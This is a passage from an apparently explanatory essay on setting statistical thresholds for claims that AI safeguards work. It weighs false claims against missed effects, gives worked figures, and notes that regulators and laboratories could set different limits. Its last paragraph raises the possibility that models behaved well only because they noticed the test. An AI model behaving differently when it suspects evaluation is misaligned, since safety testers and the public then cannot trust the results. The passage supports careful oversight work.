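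Only the ratio of the harm from a false claim to the harm from a missed effect matters, and it can be modest even when both harms are enormous. If a laboratory wrongly rejects a safeguard that would have stopped an attack, the result may be as bad as if it had wrongly trusted a useless one. A false claim is clearly worse only if it leads people to do something they otherwise wouldn't, such as releasing a more dangerous model or removing another safeguard. People can often judge whether it would do so without knowing how many deaths an attack would cause.

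The threshold also changes slowly with the ratio, because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. If a false claim is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed effect, the threshold in the example is 2.5, 3.4 or 4.4. A working intervention's chance of passing falls much faster, from 50% to 18% and then 3%. At the highest ratio, the trial is too small to justify the claim. With four times as many requests, a working intervention would pass 83% of the time even at that ratio.

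Researchers can also report the result so that readers can decide for themselves how much worse a false claim is than a missed effect. With the same assumptions, a measured effect of 2.5 justifies a claim if a false claim is up to about 10 times as bad as a missed effect, and a measured effect of 3.5 justifies it up to about 119 times. A regulator and a laboratory could then agree on the evidence while setting different limits. For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate how bad each kind of error is, leaving the decision to the FDA. The people exposed to an AI risk could have a similar role, although for a catastrophic risk that may be almost everyone.

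Estimates of harm can improve over time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected harm. Its method divides each risk into scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and updates the estimate as tests improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a margin of safety for the remaining uncertainty.

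These replies answer the claim that a conventional threshold avoids guessing how harmful each kind of error is, but they don't make very small error rates believable. A threshold of 4.4 allows a false claim about 7 times in a million if the errors follow a bell curve, and a study of a few models can't check whether they do so that far from the centre. The figure also leaves out the possibility that the models behaved well because they noticed the test, which is far more likely than 7 in a million. So if a false claim would be catastrophic, passing even a very strict test is a poor reason to remove other safeguards.
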